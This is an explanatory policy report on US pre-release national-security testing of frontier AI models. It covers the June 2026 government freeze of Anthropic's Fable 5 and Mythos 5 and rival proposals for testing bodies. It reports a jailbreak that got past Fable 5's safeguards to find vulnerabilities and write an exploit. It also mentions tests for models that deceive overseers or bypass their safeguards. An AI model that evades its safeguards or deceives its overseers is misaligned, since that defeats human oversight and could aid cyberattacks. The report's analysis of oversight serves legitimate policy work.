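# Proposals for a US-led body to test frontier AI models for national security risks, and why it has been slow to form

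## How the US government tests frontier models, and the freeze of June 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Definitions differ, but in mid-2026 any of them would have included the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models write software, answer hard scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same skills could help someone break into a power company's network or grow a dangerous virus. Since 2024 the US government has therefore tested some frontier models before their public release, by agreement with the companies that build them, known as frontier developers. In June 2026 no federal law required a developer to submit a model for testing or to wait for the result before releasing it.

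That month the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to force two Anthropic models offline, and White House officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. In June and July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, each proposed a standing US arrangement for testing frontier models before release. The proposals differed on who should run the tests and whether a failed test should block a release.

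### What the tests look for

Pre-release testing is meant to show what a model could do for someone who meant harm. Federal agencies formed a joint taskforce on the subject in November 2024. Its areas included nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, and cyber security, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many researchers also worry that a model might mislead the people supervising it, or act against their wishes in ways they cannot stop. Hassabis wants a future testing body to check for deceptive abilities as well as cyber and biological ones, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

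In 2026, OpenAI ran one such test on its model GPT-5.6 Sol to see how far it could get, unaided, towards breaking into two web browsers, Firefox and Chromium (the open-source code beneath Google Chrome). According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete, working attack. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Cyber Critical" level of its own safety policy, but acknowledged that no threshold captures every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Another tester could reasonably have set the threshold at finding the bugs.

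Testers often measure a model's raw ability on a copy from which the developer has removed the safeguards. They also attack the safeguards. These include the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block harmful requests or answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Much of the dispute in June was about whether a jailbreak somebody had found was narrow or universal.

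Public debate about testing often merges four jobs: writing the standards, running the tests, deciding whether a model may be released, and enforcing that decision. Writing the standards means choosing which abilities to test, how to test them, and what result counts as a pass. One body could do all four jobs, but they require different resources. Running tests takes engineers, computing power and security clearances, whereas enforcement takes legal authority. A developer can, without contradiction, want the government to test its models and oppose giving the testers a veto.

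### CAISI and what it can compel

The government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST that the Biden administration founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The institute also became chair of the 2024 taskforce, which lets it draw on the National Security Agency, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies. It can hardly test for nuclear risks without them, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

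Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute under its present name in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified settings.

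Developers take part in this testing voluntarily. CAISI cannot demand a model, delay a launch or penalise a developer that releases a model after a bad result, and NIST writes only of "voluntary product improvements". CAISI had made some start on standards, but they were unclear. In response to the May agreements, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that CAISI would need to "define, and publish, what it's testing for", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

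A Biden-era rule required developers to submit safety test results to the government, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day in office as overly burdensome (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to build a voluntary replacement, under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. Agencies had until August to work out the cyber tests, but trouble started ten days after the signing.

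### Mythos, Fable and the order of 12 June

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had changed the administration's mind about testing when it announced Claude Mythos, a model it said was too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding serious software flaws. The company shared it with selected security vendors, large technology companies and the US government through a programme named Project Glasswing. Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Attackers could exploit such flaws if they learned of them before defenders could repair them. The White House began to reconsider its hands-off policy, and by May it was weighing mandatory reviews of all new models, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

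Early in June, before the freeze, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter asking for regulation that could block unsafe releases. On 9 June the company launched two versions of a new model: Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had much heavier safeguards and went to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak.

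Fable 5 was available for three days. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he feared users could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models. Amazon also passed on a report by its own researchers. At 1pm the next day, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models because of a "national security threat", according to Axios (2026), which relied largely on a source at the company. Anthropic asked what the threat was but got no details. The source also said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5 after the earlier tests.

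A letter from Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that he saw a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

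### What the order rested on

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department uses these letters fairly regularly, for instance to keep chip-making equipment from named buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

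The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised industry three times, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. People use Fable 5 in that way. The military intelligence regulation concerns specific countries, but the order covered citizens of allied states. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June.

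Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter before it went out and that the law did not require such a review. An ordinary licence application would have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler denied that a telephone call had prompted the order, which he said rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. CAISI, which tests models, and the bureau, which can stop them, are separate offices of the Commerce Department, and no public document connected a finding by CAISI to an action by the bureau.

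It is still hard to establish what the evaluation contained, because officials and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of the evidence. Officials told reporters that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic describes a much smaller finding, in which the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it tested other models, weaker ones including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it.

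The dispute is partly about facts, which a published test report could have settled, and partly about the standard. Fable 5 failed if the standard is that nobody can get round a model's safeguards, but Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards fall to narrow jailbreaks and that such a rule would halt all new releases. If the standard is instead whether a jailbreak gives an attacker something that other available tools do not, the Amazon finding looks minor, provided Anthropic's comparison is right. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Her view is useful support for Anthropic, though the company had picked her to read the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing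 that the order took good tools away from defenders.

Anthropic's conduct may have mattered as well as its model. A senior official complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning, and several sources said that the government had told it to expect Fable 5 to be the first test case for the new executive order. People close to Anthropic replied that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and had never refused to fix anything. Relations were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 19 June the president contradicted his officials, saying in an interview that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (summarised in Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security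 Threat*, 2026). No written rule specified how fast a developer had to respond to a warning, or what it was entitled to see before responding.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Sam Liccardo's office released. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other models still on the market had the same capability, what criteria would restore access, and who in the administration would decide.

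### How access came back

Access returned in two steps through negotiation, with Anthropic's technical staff meeting officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying that appropriate safeguards were now in place, and released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to alter it "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

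On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests, which the system passes to an older model. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's own account of CAISI's view, but if it is fair, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick banned the model.

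Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work beside the government's evaluators, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If officials and the company had shared such a scale on 12 June, they could at least have debated severity using the same criteria. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which change or assurance had persuaded officials to withdraw the order, so another developer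 could not tell from the outcome what it would have to do in the same position.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one in charge of cyber policy and the other of science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

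OpenAI complied and opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. It had expected a staggered release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company would send customers' names to the government, which would give feedback. After more meetings and more testing by CAISI, the administration cleared a general launch on 7 July, and OpenAI set it for 9 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

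OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and legally it was, because no licence requirement applied to GPT-5.6. But Anthropic's models had become unavailable two weeks earlier. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies had learned from this that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

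### The complaint about procedure

Both companies objected to how officials had reached their decisions, but neither objected to testing itself. Anthropic restated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the 12 June order met none of those conditions. OpenAI did not want customer-by-customer approval to become the "long-term default" and asked for "a repeatable process". Hassabis, whose company had lost nothing in June, called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call" in his Axios interview.

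Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describing an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Critics told them that without published criteria or a route of appeal, officials could favour one company over another. Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), published in the defence journal War on the Rocks, argues that without a trusted body to check them, "private, unvalidated corporate claims" end up deciding public outcomes. He uses Amazon's report as his example, which is fair because nobody outside the government knows whether a third party validated the findings before Lutnick acted on them.

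Some of Trump's allies had other objections. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, thought it was a mistake to restrict access to the best American models at all, because this would slow US companies in their race with China. Most of the investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* objected to the unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation and said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

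Kessler conceded part of the point when he told the House committee that he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". The administration finished its voluntary cyber tests at the start of August, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, had complained at the July hearing that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing open rules that apply to everyone.

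## The proposal for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight

Google and Hassabis want a private organisation, funded by AI developers and supervised by a federal agency, to do much of what Commerce Department letters did in June. Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, had argued for such an arrangement in April, before the freeze, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Google published its version on 25 June and Hassabis published his on 14 July. Within days it emerged that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to write.

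All four versions borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), meaning a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities in the United States, and more than 3,000 do. FINRA writes the detailed rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and staff supervision, but the SEC has final authority and can add to or remove them. A full rewrite of a rule goes out for public comment before approval and often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

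FINRA also inspects its member firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A firm that disputes a decision can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Thomas's April article applies most of this to AI. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join an SRO, which would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates some safety work. In Thomas's example, the developer of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk would have to submit the results of further tests, and poor results would mean more safeguards or no release. If the developer released the model without finishing the process, the SRO could suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law.

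### The case for the model

Thomas argues that a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. He points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because it saw little sense in binding itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". A rule that binds every developer would remove this disadvantage. Developers can't easily agree on one among themselves because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, but Congress can exempt an SRO from that law. Hassabis describes the same problem in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems if they have "the time and space", but thinks they have neither because of the commercial and geopolitical race.

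Supporters also doubt that a government office could do the work. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) states, "Frontier AI is moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy." Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in a podcast interview that a law can fix a standard for years, while models advance every few months (Frazier and Walker, *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*, 2026). Pay is another obstacle. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which a private body could pay but a federal agency could not.

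Thomas also argues that a private non-profit would be more independent of the president than a new federal regulator. The court decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but the president could not dismiss a non-profit's board. After the events of June, developers had an obvious reason to want that independence.

The argument about competition works only if membership is compulsory, since a developer that delays a launch to satisfy a voluntary body loses customers to one that doesn't. The argument about pay and speed rests more on Congress's past practice than on legal limits. Thomas accepts that Congress could let an ordinary agency charge fees, pay market salaries and write rules quickly, but he says it has never given a direct regulator those freedoms and has repeatedly given them to SROs in finance, electricity and horse racing.

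### What Hassabis proposes

Hassabis's proposed "Standards Body" would decide what to test and how, and would also run tests. It would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, and a model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class". The body would raise or replace the thresholds as models improved. Any organisation with a Frontier-class model would become a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, keep its systems secure, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Weaker models, for example from a start-up or a university, would be exempt. Hassabis expects developers to want the label, and told Axios that it would be a "prestige kind of asset to have".

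At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models "up to 30 days before release", the same window as in the June executive order. Read literally, this is a maximum, so a developer that handed over a model three days before launch would have done what Hassabis asks. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much heavier demand.

The tests would cover cyber and biological threats and other high-risk subjects. For tests related to national security, the body would work with federal agencies and the National Laboratories, government research centres that include the designers of US nuclear weapons. Some tests would check whether a model working on its own tried to bypass its safeguards or showed signs of deceiving people. Hassabis also wants the body to check that developers watermark AI-generated images and that people can read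 a model's written reasoning. He does not say whether a missing watermark could hold up a model's release the way help with a virus could.

The body would revise its tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and drop any that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It would write the early tests in consultation with the developers whose models it was testing. Once it had enough expertise, it would write held-out tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

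Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis writes, "formalisation could quickly follow". A frontier model would then have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the US market, regardless of where it came from or whether its developer kept it private. If the danger grew, the rules could tighten further, up to "coordinating a slowdown in development" among the frontier developers. That would be the body's greatest power, but Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or how anyone would check that rivals had slowed down. He told Axios that he wanted the body operating within months, ideally before the end of 2026.

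### Google's more detailed version

Google calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Hassabis runs a Google division, but his plan differs from Google's. His body would examine the model itself before a release, while Google would have outside auditors examine the company first and the model later.

Each developer would publish a safety framework that sets out levels of risk, the safeguards for each level, how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, and what it would do in an emergency. An independent audit firm would check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and done appropriate testing. In the longer term, developers might have to submit the models themselves to outside auditors, but only once the FARO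 had settled on technical standards. Even the early audits seem to be optional, since Walker (2026) calls them voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

Google is more specific than Hassabis about who would belong and who would supervise. It suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department could supervise the FARO and hold a final veto over it. A developer would become a member by building a frontier model, defined at first as one trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Google considers this a poor measure of risk and wants the FARO or NIST to replace it quickly with one based on what a model can do, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon.

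The white paper also proposes protections for the companies under audit. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, a developer could correct problems before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. The public could therefore read a developer's promises but not the auditor's findings on whether it kept them. Google argues that a public report could expose weaknesses to attackers and trade secrets to rivals. Both risks are real, but publishing a summary would largely avoid them.

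National security testing would continue separately. Developers would give the government early access to their most capable models under the June executive order, and Walker told Frazier that the FARO would complement classified testing by the agencies and laboratories.

### The version that reached the White House

Bessent's plan is known only from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan would create an independent regulator that vets the safety of AI models and reports to the SEC. In mid-July, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

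Bessent's framework would give banks and AI developers a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers wanted consistent treatment. Neither Hassabis nor Google proposes a role for Wall Street. It was unclear which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

The SEC was a natural choice in one respect, because it has long supervised such bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also supervises one, the SRO for the electricity grid, although Kahn calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to do so. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the technical staff and the arrangements for secret work needed to judge a model's cyber or biological abilities. He would build the supervising agency out of CAISI instead.

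### What the plans take from FINRA

Hassabis and Google propose a body that, like FINRA, would be funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency. They are much less definite about giving it the powers FINRA has to make its members comply.

| | FINRA | Hassabis | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary at first; later, a pass is a condition of US release | Developers of frontier models become members; audits voluntary at first |
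| Control of the rules | SEC approves and can change them | Federal oversight, agency not named | Supervising agency has a veto |
| Checks | FINRA's own examinations and investigations | Tests of each frontier model | Yearly outside audits; developer's own statement before release |
| Penalties | Fines, compensation, suspension, permanent bars | No US release after a failed test, in the compulsory phase | None specified |
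| Appeals | Within FINRA, then SEC, then federal court | None described | None described |

Thomas made the same complaint at the end of July, when he called enforcement the least developed part of the proposals. FINRA's approach is also harder to apply to AI models because FINRA mostly examines firms that are already trading and punishes what they have done, whereas Hassabis wants a decision before release about what strangers might later do with a model.

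### One model through the 30 days

In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, someone has to run the benchmarks before a model is released to find out whether it is frontier-class. Hassabis does not say who would run them, and at that point nobody outside the company has the model.

On 1 March the developer hands over the model. The testers would want a copy without safeguards, but under a voluntary scheme the developer can decide what to provide. Companies now grant access as they see fit, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three specialists, two of them former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency and NIST.

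If a National Laboratory found on 15 March that the model gave a novice real help in making a dangerous virus, the standards body would tell the developer. The developer could then train the model further, add a classifier, postpone the launch or go ahead on 31 March, and the body could not stop it. Hassabis does not say whether the public would be told of the result, which might be secret. The government could still intervene with an export order, as it did in June, because his plan would not remove that power. A developer that feared such an order might be reluctant to volunteer a model.

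In the compulsory phase, the same finding could keep the model off the US market. Hassabis does not say whether the body's technical staff, its board or the federal agency whose laboratory ran the test would declare that the model had failed. If the evidence was classified, the developer might learn that its model had failed without learning enough to fix it.

If the developer does find a fix and submits it on 29 March, it is unclear whether the tests would start again, or whether the developer could go ahead on 31 March before the body had finished. A limit on how early developers share a model does not set a deadline for the testers' decision.

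The developer might instead dispute the finding. Under Thomas's proposal, the SRO's staff and the company would first try to agree on a remedy. If they could not, a formal decision would follow, which the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, the supervising agency and a federal court. This is close to FINRA's procedure and would have given Anthropic far more recourse than it had in June. But it could be too slow, because developers release new models every few months and a model would be obsolete by the time its developer won a year-long appeal. An AI body would need deadlines for appeals, or a way to allow limited release while an appeal was pending.

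In the early stage of Google's plan, the developer would release the model on 31 March with its own attestation. Auditors might not arrive until the following winter, and they would check whether the company had followed its own framework. Unless the developer had also given the government early access, no outsider would have had to test the model.

None of the plans fully covers a case like Fable 5, where the alarm came after the public had access. Hassabis addresses such cases in one sentence, which has developers "work with the Standards Body" on critical weaknesses found after release. He does not say whether the body could order a model's withdrawal, or what evidence it would need.

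### Endorsements and Bengio's objection

Hassabis spent months briefing the administration, rival developers and European officials before he published the proposal, and it was warmly received. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, as well as from the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal "thoughtful". Musk also thought it a good starting point for discussion, which does not commit him to supporting it. David Sacks, who generally opposes technology regulation, said at first that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

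Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads research at the safety non-profit LawZero, objected to making the system voluntary at first. He told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic argument for this, but there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards. Hassabis suggests outside auditors, but only to help with the testing.

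Kahn reports no reply from Hassabis, but the essay partly provides one by requiring that the tests work before they become binding. That condition is reasonable. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a compulsory pass based on a bad test could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. But Hassabis does not say when the tests would become binding, how their success would be measured or who would judge it. If developers had a say in when the tests were good enough, they could delay the compulsory phase indefinitely by finding fault with them. Hassabis could meet Bengio's objection without fixing a date by stating in advance who would assess the tests and what evidence would be enough. As a partial solution, Thomas suggests that the government buy AI only from developers that meet the standards until Congress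 makes them binding.

### A body without the government

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order had stalled inside the administration.

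The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for pre-release testing and safety incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Its enforcement powers were still undefined. The planners had not settled whether it would test models itself, 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Some of them thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job and wanted the new body to add its own tests.

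The companies cite FINRA as their model, but their planned authority would not be a self-regulatory organization (SRO) because no agency would supervise it. In April, Thomas had said that the Frontier Model Forum would need authority from Congress, compulsory membership and government oversight to become an SRO. The new authority would start with none of these, and without an exemption from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails, but objected to his largest competitors writing them.

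## The proposals for a government tester, with or without power to block a release

Before Google and Hassabis proposed an industry body, Anthropic and OpenAI had each asked the federal government to require outside testing of frontier models. OpenAI published its plan on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic followed in the week of the order against Fable 5. Both plans give a federal agency the central role, but Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a release after a bad test result, while OpenAI would leave that decision to the developer.

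### Anthropic's aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He would model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any frontier model that falls short of high safety standards. In 2025 Anthropic had supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei explains that the exact form of the dangers was still unclear then, so stricter rules might have missed them. He thinks Mythos made the danger clear for cyberattacks, and that biological risks may follow soon.

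In a companion document, *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes to cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of Google's, but the financial one would exempt universities and most start-ups. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The list omits nuclear and chemical weapons, which the federal taskforce of 2024 covers.

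Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and, within six months of the law's enactment, engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator, which could be a private organisation, would see the unredacted report, get access to the developer's most capable models and publish a critique. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do this work, and Amodei would accept either an agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects. To stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator, officials could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

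The government's indispensable job in this plan is therefore to act on the results. Anthropic lists four grounds on which an agency could do so:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The assessment found that the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

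The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use.

It is less clear when this power would begin. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's plan as a power to block releases "from Day 1". That is stronger than Anthropic's own text, which presents blocking as one of several possible approaches and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter one and reconsider as models advance. The phrase "as deployed" is also ambiguous. If it means models already in use, the agency could block a developer's next release because of its previous one, but might have no grounds to stop the first dangerous model. Amodei's essay is less open to that reading because it calls for blocking or reversing releases.

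### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build on CAISI. Congress would make the office permanent, fund it and let it pay competitive salaries, and its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked and what risk remained, and would recommend changes, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, and then make its own decision about deployment.

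The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Thresholds would determine which later versions of a model needed a new evaluation, so that minor updates would not require one.

OpenAI's arguments against a veto are brief and scattered through the document. CAISI would in effect be a new institution, and OpenAI wants it to build expertise and credibility before it takes on more duties. The company also does not want testing to discourage "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. It prefers many outside testers to "a single institutional gatekeeper".

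These reasons fit poorly with OpenAI's statement that society should decide how to manage frontier risks through representative government, "not by private companies acting alone", since whether to release a model after a bad federal evaluation seems to be such a decision. In CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, called the plan "an evidence-producing regime rather than an accountability-producing one". Shreeya Deshpande of Everest Group told the same outlet that it was a credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing, but that its success would depend on CAISI's technical capacity and on enforcement.

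### The case for a veto, premise by premise

Supporters of a veto argue that some harms cannot be undone. Anthropic chose its four risks partly because the damage would be "difficult to reverse". This argument is most convincing for biology. If a model helped someone release a contagious virus, withdrawing the model the next day would not stop the virus from spreading. The argument is less convincing for many cyber risks, because software companies can repair flaws and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours. OpenAI's gradual releases suit those cases, because early misuse serves as a warning while the damage is still small. They help little if the first serious misuse is catastrophic, or if the developer has let people download the model and cannot recall the copies.

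Delays can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure. But a test that takes a few weeks would delay benefits like cures by about that long, so this is mainly an argument against long or careless bans.

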